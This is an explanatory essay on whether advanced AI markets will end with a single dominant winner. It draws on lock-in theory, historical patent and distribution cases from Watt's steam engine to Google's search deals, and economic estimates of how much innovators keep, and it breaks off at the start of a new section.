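# Winner-takes-all dynamics in transformative technology, and whether advanced AI can be treated as business as usual

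## What do "winner takes all" and "business as usual" mean?

A contest is winner-takes-all when a small or early advantage brings one participant all or nearly all of the reward. Some researchers believe that the race to build advanced AI is such a contest, and that whoever builds it first could keep the lead permanently. Others expect advanced AI to spread from its inventors to everyone else, as electricity did.

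"Advanced AI" means AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work, including AI research itself. Much of the literature uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for roughly the same thing. RAND (2025), a policy research organisation, for example, uses AGI for systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) describes two views. In one, the economics of past technologies also applies to AI. Rivals invest and imitate, early leads erode, and the main uncertainty is the speed of diffusion, the spread of a technology to users, firms and countries that did not invent it. In the other, AI may differ from earlier general-purpose technologies (those that, like electricity, are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions). A leader could then become so entrenched that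 no later effort by a rival would restore the balance.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually. By "normal" they mean that AI will take decades to transform the economy and will stay under the control of people and institutions. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean minor. They distinguish four stages: the invention of a method, such as the large language model; innovation, which turns the method into products; adoption by a person or firm; and diffusion through society. In their view, each stage has its own speed limit, so a laboratory can be far ahead in methods while most of the economy has barely changed.

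### Two questions that people run together

Under business as usual, the developer of a technology owns it and decides what to sell, to whom and at what price. Competition and general law (contract, liability, antitrust) set the limits.

Whether that arrangement can hold for advanced AI depends on whether a single actor ends up with the technology, and on whether ordinary institutions can deal with what the technology does, however many actors hold it. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reported that in an August 2026 argument over the AI company Anthropic, the investor David Sacks described the choice about frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) as one between "too powerful to distribute" and "too powerful to centralize". That framing leaves out the possibility that a technology is both, or neither.

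The answers can come apart in either direction:

| | Ordinary institutions can cope | Ordinary institutions cannot cope |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | A telephone monopoly under a price regulator | A company or state strong enough to ignore courts and rivals |
| Many holders | Cars, electric motors | A cheap recipe for a dangerous pathogen |

The Bell company ran most of the American telephone network for decades, but regulators and courts kept final authority over it. In the pathogen case, by contrast, ten competing suppliers of the recipe would be worse than one, so antitrust law, which exists to keep suppliers competing, would not help.

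The two questions affect each other. A company that takes the whole market may grow strong enough to influence the institutions around it, and a licensing rule strict enough to contain a dangerous technology may leave only one or two firms able to comply. But evidence on one question is weak evidence on the other. Market shares and the rate of entry help predict whether there will be a single winner. Even in a market with many competitors, though, courts, insurers and regulators may be unable to trace a harm to somebody and correct it in time.

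### Winning a market, an economy or the world

People also use "winning" to describe very different amounts of power. A firm can win a product market, as when most buyers of video recorders choose its format. The firm gets rich, and everyone else carries on much as before.

A whole economy can also pull away from the others, which Sytsma calls decisive economic advantage. AI capability, the use of AI in production and the investment that follows reinforce one another, and the leader's gap in productivity and income widens until the follower can no longer close it on any timescale that matters. (Sytsma uses a 100-fold income gap to classify his simulations, but it is not part of his definition.) By contrast, he uses "first-mover advantage" to mean an initial lead with a time limit. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems in a self-reinforcing loop, would be one route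 to decisive economic advantage, but in Sytsma's model slower accumulation can also lead to it. The winning economy might contain a dozen AI companies, none of which dominates its own market.

"Winner takes all" can also refer to power among states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Many people in security policy have something like this in mind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn of an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will hold an overwhelming and enduring advantage over its rivals. They consider that expectation dangerous whether or not it is true.

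An argument that holds at one of these scales needs a further premise to hold at the next. For example, a company with 90% of the market for AI models is still subject to the laws of a state with an army. Sytsma describes decisive economic advantage as a capacity for dominance, distinct from any political intention to use it.

### Why some markets end with one seller

The simplest reason is arithmetic. Take a product that costs F to develop and c for each copy after that. A seller of q copies has an average cost of

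F/q + c.

Suppose the fixed cost F is $100 million and the cost per copy c is $2. A seller of 50 million copies has an average cost of $4, and a rival that sells 10 million has an average cost of $12. At a price of $6, the large seller makes a profit of $100 million and the small one loses $60 million. A seller needs F/(p − c) customers to break even at a price p. At $6 that is 25 million, so a market of 60 million buyers has room for only two sellers. At $4 each seller needs 50 million customers, so the same market has room for only one.

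By the same formula, this advantage shrinks as both sellers grow. If sales grow tenfold, to 500 million and 100 million copies, average costs fall to $2.20 and $3.00. The leader is still cheaper, but a modest difference in quality could now make up for the 80-cent gap. The advantage also depends on how often a seller has to pay F. If the product goes out of date every year, both sellers face the same development bill each year, and the leader's remaining advantage is mostly that it has more revenue to pay it with.

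A product has network effects when each buyer gains from other people using it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one. A small seller's disadvantage therefore goes beyond cost, because having fewer users would make its product worse even if it were free.

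Learning by doing is a third source. Producers and users find out what goes wrong and fix it, so the most popular version improves fastest. Switching costs are a fourth. Staff know the old system and other equipment fits it, so existing customers will move only if an alternative is better by enough to justify the move. The last source is complementary assets, which are the things a firm needs to turn an invention into a business, such as factories, sales channels, data or chips. A firm that controls a scarce one can keep rivals out even if they have copied the invention perfectly.

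Economists group the first three under increasing returns, meaning that a product or producer becomes more attractive, or cheaper, the more people use it or the more it makes. Increasing returns don't by themselves determine which seller will win. The economist Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that the market would go to whatever firm "first gets a good start", according to the Santa Fe Institute's page *W. Brian Arthur*. The page's modern examples are Facebook against Myspace and Google against Yahoo and AltaVista. Both winners entered the market after those rivals, so a good start has to mean being ahead when the feedback takes hold, rather than simply being first on sale.

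### Arthur's model of lock-in

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, turned Marshall's remark into a model. He had set out the mechanism in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. According to IIASA, the research institute in Austria that issued the working paper, it took six years and 14 rewrites to reach publication.

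Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, choose whichever pays them more at that moment, and keep it. There are two types of buyer in equal numbers. R-types have a natural preference for A and S-types for B. Every earlier adopter of a technology raises its payoff to the next one. Arthur works with letters, but invented numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. Write nA and nB for the number of people who have already chosen each technology:

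| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Deserts the favourite when |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.2 × nA | 6 + 0.2 × nB | B leads by more than 20 |
| S-type | 5 + 0.2 × nA | 7 + 0.2 × nB | A leads by more than 10 |

The last column is the initial preference divided by the gain per adopter: 4/0.2 for the R-types and 2/0.2 for the S-types.

At first everyone follows their own taste, so each R-type who arrives adds one adopter to A and each S-type adds one to B. The order of arrival looks random to an outside observer, so A's lead goes up or down by one as if by coin toss, a process mathematicians call a random walk. Sooner or later A leads by 11 or B leads by 21, and from then on both types choose the leader. Each new adopter makes the leader more attractive still, and nobody adopts the other technology again, which Arthur calls lock-in.

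Standard random-walk results imply that, with these numbers, A wins about two times in three, because the S-types are less attached to B and A needs a smaller lead to win them over. Lock-in takes about 230 buyers on average. Averaged over both types, A is the better technology by one unit per person, yet B takes the whole market in about one run out of three. This happens even though each buyer chooses correctly, given what is on offer that day.

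Small subsidies stop working after lock-in. Once A is 1,000 adopters ahead, the government would have to pay each new buyer about 200 to choose B, compared with an initial difference in taste of 2 or 4. Early on, a handful of buyers could have changed the result.

All this depends on returns that keep rising. Arthur shows that if payoffs don't change with adoption, the two technologies each end up with half the market, and that if payoffs fall with adoption, they also share it, because buyers keep turning to whichever is behind. Hydroelectric power is his example of falling returns, because the good dam sites are used first. Even rising returns may not produce a single winner if they level off early enough. Among the technologies he lists as having coexisted are the ring and the mule, two cotton-spinning machines that shared the market up to the 1920s because they suited different grades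 of cotton.

The winner in Arthur's model is a technology that nobody owns. He assumes that both technologies are open to all and that nobody can patent them, price them strategically or sponsor them. He also assumes that buyers can't wait and that their choices don't depend on what they expect others to do later. In his opening example, drivers on an island settle on one side of the road, and that side takes the entire "market" without earning anyone money. A technology can therefore lock in while firms still compete fiercely. Concluding that one company will end up in control requires extra assumptions about ownership.

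### Does the worse product really win?

Liebowitz and Margolis are the best-known critics of Arthur's conclusion. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they use "path dependence" as a general term for outcomes that depend on earlier choices, and they think that writers on the subject slide between a harmless sense of it and a damaging one. An early choice may stick and do no harm, like the side on which a person parts their hair. It may turn out badly in a way nobody could have known. Or it may turn out badly even though somebody could have known better at the time and a feasible remedy existed. Only this last case, which they call third-degree path dependence, is an avoidable market error, and they doubt that it happens often.

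Liebowitz and Margolis argue from an example Arthur gave in 1989. The first buyer gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, so he chooses A, and so does everyone after him. But B improves faster with use, and would have been the better choice for a large enough population. (The crossover comes after 30 or 50 adoptions, depending on how one reads the table of payoffs.) Liebowitz and Margolis ask who would know these payoffs. If nobody does, choosing A was reasonable. If buyers do, they can foresee that B will be better and choose it together. If only a few people do, they can profit by acquiring B and paying early adopters to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that with 100 eventual adopters, an owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on these payments and an owner of B up to 2,090, so B's owner can outbid A's.

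Their main historical case is the video recorder. In their account, VHS and Sony's Betamax were nearly identical, except that the larger VHS cassette held more tape. The popular version is that Betamax was the better format and VHS won through luck. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for close to two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA brought out a VHS machine that recorded for four hours, against Betamax's two. Buyers wanted to tape whole films and football games, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States.

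The QWERTY keyboard is the other standard example. Arthur calls it manifestly inefficient for touch-typing. The economic historian Paul David repeated a claim that typists who switched to the rival Dvorak layout would recover the cost of retraining within ten days, but Liebowitz and Margolis dispute his account. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, later went further and declared claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes "without empirical support (in private markets)". Both are committed parties to the dispute, and they add that less is known about choices outside markets. Still, it seems fair of them to require evidence, beyond a standard's persistence, that a better one was available and worth the cost of switching.

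Liebowitz and Margolis deny that the *wrong* technology usually wins, but their objection is compatible with only one technology surviving, and VHS did take the market. Their remedy even pushes towards concentration, since it relies on somebody owning the better technology and recovering the early subsidies from later customers. Their video history does undermine the idea that a head start is enough, because Sony had one and lost it to a product that suited buyers better.

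### Who keeps the gain

Arthur's model leaves out owners, so it doesn't cover who gets the money. The economist David Teece addressed that question in a 1986 article on why innovators often lose out to followers. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the article, explains this by appropriability, the timing of a dominant design, and complementary assets.

Appropriability is how far an innovator can keep the gains from an innovation instead of losing them to imitators, suppliers and customers. It depends partly on the law and partly on the knowledge itself. A written formula is easier to copy than know-how that people can only pass on by demonstration. Teece calls appropriability tight where the technology is easy to protect, as with the recipe for Coca-Cola syrup, and loose where protection is almost impossible, as with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical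 method for allocating resources. He considers tight protection the exception. Patents work fairly well for new chemicals and simple mechanical devices, but rivals can "invent around" many other patents at modest cost.

In a young industry, firms compete with very different designs. Then one design becomes dominant, as the Model T did in cars, and competition shifts to price, which favors firms with scale and experience. If copying is easy, a follower's modified version may become the standard. The de Havilland Comet entered airline service several years before Boeing's 707, but its design had technical and commercial flaws, and de Havilland never recovered the lead.

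Once everyone can make the dominant design, profit depends on access to complementary assets. Some of these are generic. A plant that makes running shoes can make anybody's running shoes, so owning one gives little power. Other assets are specialised to the innovation, or they and the innovation depend on each other, as Mazda's rotary engine and its special repair shops did. Where imitation is easy and these specialised or mutually dependent assets are scarce, their owners can end up with most of the profit, even if someone else had the idea.

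EMI, the British electronics and record company, is Teece's leading case. One of its engineers developed the CAT scanner, which Teece calls the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI launched it in the United States in 1973, lost the market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. IBM is his opposite case. Its 1981 personal computer contained no advanced technology, yet IBM had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984. Teece thought IBM might have permanently overtaken Apple. But IBM sold its personal computer business in 2005, so his framework explained how a follower could win better than it predicted how long the win would last.

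The framework applies fairly directly to AI. Compute (the processing capacity used to train and run models), customers and proprietary data are all complementary assets. A developer that releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, gives up most of its control over copying. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and how much the developer earns from it depends on who owns the hardware and who already has the customers.

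## How did past inventors control products and their distribution?

A patent lets its owner forbid others to make or use an invention, but the owner still needs factories and customers. Inventors who kept control for long usually combined the patent with something else, such as a lease, a chain of licensed dealers or a contract that kept rivals out of distribution channels. In Teece's terms, they sought to control the complementary assets as well as the invention. The six cases below, from steam engines to internet search, show several means of control.

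### Boulton and Watt: a third of the savings

James Watt patented his improvement to the steam engine in 1769, when steam engines had been pumping water out of British mines for more than half a century. In Thomas Newcomen's older engine, a spray of cold water condensed the steam inside the cylinder, so every stroke wasted heat in reheating the cylinder. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot, which cut fuel use by half or more. British patents normally ran for 14 years, but in 1775 Watt and his new partner, the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, got Parliament to extend this one to 1800.

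For most of that time the partners made few engines themselves. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine write in *Against Intellectual Monopoly* that independent contractors produced most of the parts, while Boulton and Watt oversaw the assembly and earned their income mainly from royalties. The usual royalty for a pumping engine was one third of the value of the coal it saved compared with a Newcomen engine doing the same work. A mine that burned £1,000 of coal a year instead of £3,000 owed the partners about £667. A mechanical counter recorded the engine's strokes, so the mine owner couldn't easily understate its use. For engines that turned machinery, where there was often no older engine to compare with, the partners charged a fixed annual sum per horsepower.

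The royalty formula made each customer pay according to what the engine was worth to them. Cornish copper mines, which had to bring in their coal by sea, paid heavily. A colliery burning its own unsaleable coal saved little and could keep using Newcomen engines, which anyone was free to build. So although Boulton and Watt had a monopoly on the best engine, only about 500 of the more than 2,000 steam engines that British builders put up in the eighteenth century were theirs.

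In the 1790s many Cornish mine owners stopped paying. The partners sued, and the courts upheld the patent in 1799, a year before it ran out. By then the partners had opened their own foundry, and the firm carried on as one engine maker among several.

Boldrin and Levine think Watt's patent held back progress. By their figures, Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while the patent lasted and more than 4,000 a year in the following three decades. Fuel efficiency barely changed during the patent, then rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. They also think Watt used the patent to block the high-pressure engine, which later drove trains and steamboats. In an earlier draft, *Case Against Intellectual Monopoly*, they put the delay to the industrial revolution at "a decade or two". They suggest that rivals withheld their designs until 1800 to avoid the fate of Jonathan Hornblower,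 an engineer whose two-cylinder engine Boulton and Watt had attacked as an infringement.

The economists George Selgin and John Turner replied in *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006) that this account relied on a distorted summary of the historical record. They accept that high-pressure steam arrived only after the patent expired, but *Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011) attributes the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that high-pressure engines were too dangerous. The patent may even have sped up the arrival of high-pressure steam, because Richard Trevithick revived the technology, which most engineers thought obsolete, partly to avoid the patent. According to Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010), they also argue that English law did not allow a patent on a general idea. Watt could own the condenser but not steam power itself, and an engine that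 released its used steam into the air had no condenser. *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* (Bottomley, 2021) adds archival evidence that the partners were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license.

The horsepower figures are weak evidence that the patent blocked progress. British industry grew quickly after 1800 for many reasons, and the gain in efficiency that Boldrin and Levine cite starts ten years after everyone was free to use the condenser. If rivals had already finished their designs, we would expect the gain sooner. Showing that the patent blocked progress would require a design that worked before 1800 and that the patent kept off the market. Hornblower's engine is the closest example, but it is only one case.

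### Bell: telephones for rent

Alexander Graham Bell received his main telephone patent in March 1876 and a second in January 1877. His backers decided to rent out telephones and never sell them. Selling would have brought in money faster, which the young company badly needed, but by keeping ownership it could collect rent every year, decide what customers connected their telephones to, and take the telephones back.

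The Bell company then licensed local operators to run telephone exchanges. Each operator had its own territory and used only Bell telephones, which it rented to subscribers. Bell took shares in the operators in return for permanent licences. In 1881 it bought control of Western Electric, which became the manufacturer for the whole system.

Bell's most dangerous early rival was the telegraph company Western Union, which had more money than Bell and good equipment designed by Thomas Edison and Elisha Gray. Bell sued, and in 1879 Western Union agreed to leave the telephone business in exchange for a fifth of Bell's telephone rentals for 17 years. Bell's lawyers brought about 600 patent suits in all, and in 1888 the Supreme Court upheld the patents by four votes to three.

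The two patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Bell had also acquired a later patent on Emile Berliner's transmitter, which might have prolonged the monopoly, but court rulings left it too narrow to stop competitors. Thousands of independent companies and farmers' cooperatives set up exchanges, many in small towns that Bell had not wired. By 1907 they served nearly half of the country's roughly six million telephones, and Bell's revenue per telephone had fallen by about half since 1895.

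The competition didn't last. A telephone is more useful the more people it can reach, and Bell had the best long-distance lines. For years it refused to connect them to competing independents, so a merchant who needed to call another city needed a Bell telephone, even if an independent charged less. Where two systems served the same town, businesses often had to rent telephones from both. After 1907, under its president Theodore Vail, Bell (by then called AT&T) bought many rivals and argued that the country needed a single, regulated telephone system.

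The government both restrained AT&T and helped it keep its monopoly. In 1913, facing an antitrust case, AT&T promised to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines and to stop buying direct competitors without official approval. In 1921 Congress made such mergers easier again. State and later federal regulators largely accepted the monopoly in return for setting its rates. By the middle of the century AT&T controlled about 85% of local telephone service and nearly all long-distance service, even though patent protection for Bell's original telephone had ended half a century earlier.

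In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The settlement of January 1956 left the company whole but required AT&T to license all its existing patents without royalties, with some exceptions for a few large electrical companies, and to license future ones on reasonable terms. The patents included those on the transistor, which AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, had invented in 1947. AT&T also had to stay out of most businesses other than telephone service.

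Martin Watzinger and his co-authors measured the effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. They counted how often other companies' later patents cited nearly 8,000 Bell patents, as a sign that those companies had built on the inventions. They compared the Bell patents with others of the same age and technology that had attracted similar numbers of citations before the lawsuit. Over the five years after the decree, citations to the Bell patents rose by about 17% relative to the comparison group, and young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

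They found no such increase in telephone equipment. Anyone could now use Bell's patents to make a telephone exchange, but the main buyers were still Bell's own operating companies, which bought from Western Electric. Citations are an imperfect measure, since a company may use an idea without citing it. Still, the contrast between industries suggests that the patents were not the only barrier to competitors.

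Bell's control over customers' telephones lasted even longer. The federal regulator did not require AT&T to let customers attach other companies' devices to its network until 1968, and rented telephones remained common into the 1980s. A second antitrust case, begun in 1974, broke up the Bell System in 1984.

### The film trust: one patent to control another product

In 1908 Edison's company and its main rivals in the American film business stopped suing one another and put their patents into a joint venture, the Motion Picture Patents Company. It held patents on cameras, projectors and film itself. Its members produced or imported almost all the films American cinemas showed.

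The company used its patents on machines to control films. A cinema owner who used a patented projector had to take out a licence, pay $2 a week and show only films from licensed producers. Distributors could rent those films only to licensed cinemas and had to send the prints back afterwards. Eastman Kodak, by far the leading maker of film stock, agreed to sell it only to licensed producers. Outsiders therefore had trouble buying film stock and finding cinemas to show their films. From 1910 the members also bought distributors, and by 1912 they had acquired nearly all the licensed ones. The notable exception was William Fox, whose complaints helped to start the government's antitrust case.

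Outsiders still got round the system by importing film stock, using cameras that they hoped didn't infringe the trust's patents, and supplying cinema owners who resented the weekly fee. In 1911, Kodak won the right to sell film stock to these independents. Several of them also took up longer films with named stars sooner than most of the trust's members, who had standardised on short films at uniform prices.

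A federal court ruled against the trust in 1915, holding that the restrictions went far beyond what the companies needed to protect their patents. In 1917 the Supreme Court decided a narrower question, in a case against the independent producer Universal. A notice on a projector limited the buyer to using it with the trust's licensed films. The patent on the film had expired in 1914, so the trust was relying on a patent for part of the projector to control films that it no longer had a patent on. The Supreme Court held that a patent covers the invention described in it and gives no power over unpatented supplies used with it.

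By 1917 the trust had little commercial power left, so the courts confirmed a defeat that was already well under way. But several of the companies that had fought the trust, or grown up in its place, then took control of distribution themselves. They bought cinemas and made other cinemas take films in blocks. The Supreme Court ruled against those practices in 1948.

### The Wright brothers: a strong patent and little else

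In 1906, Orville and Wilbur Wright patented their method of controlling an aeroplane. They twisted the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, and used the rudder to correct the resulting turn. The patent's claims were broad enough that American courts applied them to ailerons, the hinged flaps that other builders used for the same purpose and aeroplanes still have.

The Wright brothers used their patent mainly in court. In 1909 they sued Glenn Curtiss, their most successful American competitor, and they also took legal action against foreign pilots who came to fly at American exhibitions. An appeals court ruled in the Wrights' favour in January 1914. Wilbur had died in 1912, so it was Orville who demanded a 20% royalty on rivals' aeroplanes. He sold the company in 1915, when it had built only about 120 aeroplanes. Curtiss kept building throughout the dispute, changed his control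 system to raise new legal questions, and overtook the Wrights as a manufacturer.

The Wright brothers won their patent case but lost control of the industry. They had no equivalent of Bell's exchanges or Western Electric, and aeroplane design was changing fast. Buyers wanted other manufacturers' aeroplanes, which were better than the Wrights' but still covered by their patent. In Europe, where the Wrights' patents were weaker or tied up in litigation, governments bought large numbers of aircraft from local firms.

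When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the Wright company's successor and Curtiss both held patents that other manufacturers needed. The government pressed for a settlement, and Congress had already voted $1 million to acquire basic aviation patents if necessary. In July the manufacturers formed a patent pool, in which members license their patents to one another. Members paid $200 per aeroplane, of which $135 went to the Wright successor, $40 to Curtiss and the rest to the association that ran the pool. The Wright successor and Curtiss could each receive at most $2 million. The Wright successor held the most important patent in American aviation, but it received only a fixed and fairly modest fee and could not control who built aeroplanes.

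In *The Myth of the Early Aviation Patent Hold-Up*, Ron Katznelson and John Howells dispute the usual account that the patent war left the United States with almost no aircraft industry in 1917 and that the patent pool rescued it. They argue that the patents had not stopped manufacturers from producing, and that the government, as practically the only large buyer, used the pool to push royalties down. The American army had bought very few aeroplanes before the war, which would explain the industry's small size even without the Wrights' patent suits. On either account, the government ended the patent holders' control.

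### Microsoft: the browser on the desktop

Software companies have less need for patents to keep customers, because a program that many other programs depend on is hard to replace. By the late 1990s, Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of new personal computers. Developers wrote programs for Windows because it had so many users, and those programs attracted more users.

Netscape's web browser threatened that arrangement. If developers could write programs to run inside a browser, the operating system would matter less. Microsoft gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, and used its Windows licences to stop computer makers from removing it from the desktop or changing what users saw when they first switched on their computers. It also offered internet providers such as AOL a place on the desktop if they promoted Internet Explorer and kept Netscape to a small share of their customers.

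The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998, and in 2000 a judge ordered the company broken up. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the central finding, that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but threw out the break-up and sent the question of remedies back to the lower court. The eventual decree, which ran until 2011, let computer makers promote rival software, barred Microsoft from punishing them for doing so, and required the company to disclose technical information that competing programs needed to work with Windows.

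Netscape didn't recover. Internet Explorer held most of the browser market for years and then lost it to Firefox and Google's Chrome. Windows still leads on desktop computers, but Microsoft failed to gain a similar position on smartphones. It's hard to say how much of this was due to the decree. Microsoft didn't block Google's growth on Windows computers, and some observers think the antitrust case made Microsoft more cautious. But new devices and a better search engine may have been enough to weaken Microsoft's position on their own.

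### Google: buying the default

Most people use whatever search engine comes with their browser or phone. A federal court found that the way Google bought these default positions illegally protected its monopoly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) gives the best detailed account of the findings. The department wrote the brief to win an appeal, but took its figures from the trial judge's rulings.

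Google handled 80% of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020, including about 95% of those on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing was second with 6%. In 2005, Google worried that Yahoo might replace it on Apple's Safari browser, so it began paying Apple a share of its advertising revenue to be the only preset search engine. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked to be free to choose another default and still receive a share, but Google refused. Google gave Android phone makers its app store for free but required them to put a Google search box on the home screen and preload Chrome. By 2021, Google was paying $26.3 billion a year for distribution, almost four times all its other search costs combined. These exclusive deals covered the access points used for about half of American searches.

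The deals brought Google both users and the data to improve its search results. Queries show what people are looking for, and clicks show which results they found useful. A search engine with more of both ranks pages better, attracts more users, sells more advertising and can bid more for the next default. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, which Microsoft would have needed over 17 years to collect. The judge also found that Google could raise the price of text advertisements, often by 5% to 15% at a time, without considering rivals' prices.

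Google says in its appeal that it won "fair and square". According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), the company points out that Apple could promote other search engines, and that the court never found that Apple or Mozilla would have picked a rival without the contracts. The U.S. Department of Justice replies that Google has not explained why it would pay $26 billion a year for positions that no rival could have won. It also points to Windows computers, where Bing is the default in Microsoft's own browser and the extra searches have helped Bing become nearly as good as Google. Both sides have a point, because Google could have the best search engine and still have paid to keep others from catching up.

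#### The remedies and generative AI

Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024 and decided the remedies in September 2025. The final judgment followed in December and runs for six years. In its main points he gave each side part of what it wanted:

| Proposed remedy | Decision | Position on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| End exclusive deals | Ordered, and default deals may last no more than one year | Google wants the whole ruling overturned |
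| Ban payments for defaults | Refused | Justice Department and states want the ban |
| Sale of the Chrome browser | Refused | Justice Department has not appealed this |
| Sharing of search data with competitors | Ordered, for a narrower set of data | Google wants it removed |
| Supply of search results to competitors | Ordered for five years, for at most 40% of a competitor's queries in the first year and less each year after | Google wants it removed |

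Generative AI, which produces text and other content on request, became a major issue during the case. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta wrote that no witness at the first trial had called products such as ChatGPT a near-term threat to search engines, whereas the first witness at the remedies hearing put them at the centre of the dispute. By then, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they used to get from search engines. Mehta thought chatbots were "not yet close" to replacing search engines, but he wanted to keep Google's dominance in search from carrying over into AI.

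He therefore applied the bans to Google's AI products, including its Gemini app. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) bars Google from making phone makers carry Gemini in order to get the app store, and from paying them to turn away a rival's chatbot. Deals to make Gemini the default must also end within a year. AI companies that plan to compete in search can obtain Google's search data and results if they meet privacy and security standards. The results are only for queries from human users in the United States, not "synthetic queries", which could limit their use for AI agents that run their own searches.

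AI also made the judge more lenient. He refused to ban payments for defaults mainly because a ban might hurt phone makers and browser companies that depend on the money. He also said continued payments were easier to accept now that AI companies, unlike older search rivals, had the funds to compete for defaults. He said he might revisit a ban if competition did not return.

Both sides appealed in early 2026. Google asks the appeals court to at least keep the data from AI companies if it upholds the ruling. As MacRumors reported, Google argues that these companies' products did not exist during the period the case covered and that the companies are succeeding without its help. The U.S. Department of Justice replies that Google itself proposed applying the ban on exclusive deals to AI products. It also cites the Microsoft decree, which the appeals court allowed to cover server software that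 had played no part in the original violation. The department warns that AI may lose its chance to open up the market if Google can keep using its monopoly profits to pay for defaults.

The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had not yet had to hand over any data, because officials were still working out the licence terms and privacy rules. Koenig (2026) reported in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* that in November the expert committee overseeing the decree told the judge that Google could supply results to AI companies while blocking "grounding", the use of search results as source material for a chatbot's answers. Grounding is a major reason chatbots need search results, so that restriction could matter as much as the right of access. The appeals court will hear the case in January 2027, as Perlman (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Tees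 Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*.

Mehta's caution about breaking up companies is not unusual. In a separate case in September 2026, another federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange and instead ordered it to change its conduct, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

### Control of the invention and control of distribution

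Watt and the Wrights got most of their power from patents, and they lost it when the patent expired or the government imposed a patent pool. Bell and Google also had customers, contracts and connections to other users, which were harder for a rival to copy than the original invention. Bell lost its patents in 1894 and still dominated American telephones 80 years later. The patents on PageRank, Google's original ranking method, had all expired by 2019, with no visible effect on Google's share of searches.

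Courts or governments ended or loosened control in most of these cases, but usually slowly. Google's exclusive arrangement with Apple was 15 years old when the Justice Department sued in 2020, and the appeal is still pending. The film trust was already failing when it lost in court. Governments also sometimes supported the holder's control. Parliament extended Watt's patent, and American regulators protected Bell's monopoly for decades while limiting its prices.

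These six cases are here because they are famous, which biases the sample. People are much more likely to remember an inventor who held a market for decades, or whose legal fight reached the highest court, than one whose competitors copied the product within a year and who never had control. The cases can show how control works and what has ended it, but not how often inventors obtain it.

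## How much of the gain did innovators keep, and for how long?

Economists and marketing researchers have studied larger samples, some of which include routine products and failures, to find out how an ordinary innovator fares. Some studies estimated what share of an innovation's value went to the innovator, and others measured how long rivals took to enter the market.

### Nordhaus's 2.2%

In the best-known estimate, the Yale economist William Nordhaus calculated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created for society. Customers got most of the rest, largely through lower prices.

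Nobody can add up the value of every innovation directly, so Nordhaus used totals for American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He used productivity growth, meaning more output from the same labour and capital, to measure what innovation had saved, and then estimated how far profits rose with it. If innovators kept the whole saving, prices would stay the same and profits would rise by the full amount, whereas if rivals copied everything at once, prices would fall by the full amount and profits wouldn't change. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the saving at first, and that this extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year.

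Suppose a new process permanently saves $100 million a year. The innovator keeps $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and about $4.5 million in the third. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so both the profits and the savings need discounting. At 9% a year, an illustrative rate that reproduces Nordhaus's total, the innovator's profits are worth about $26 million today, which is 2.2% of the roughly $1.2 billion that the whole saving is worth.

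*Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the gain. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are the profits a firm earns by innovating. An alchemist who learned to make gold from lead would have the same problem as these innovators, because gold would become cheap once others learned how.

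The method's main weakness is that profits rise and fall for many reasons, including recessions and monopoly, so it's hard to isolate the part that comes from innovation. Productivity growth also includes improvements that nobody tried to own, such as better management or the results of public research. These lower the average, so a firm may keep far more than 2.2% of the value of a product it developed for sale. The data also stop in 2001, before smartphones and most of Google's growth.

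### Single innovations and a railway

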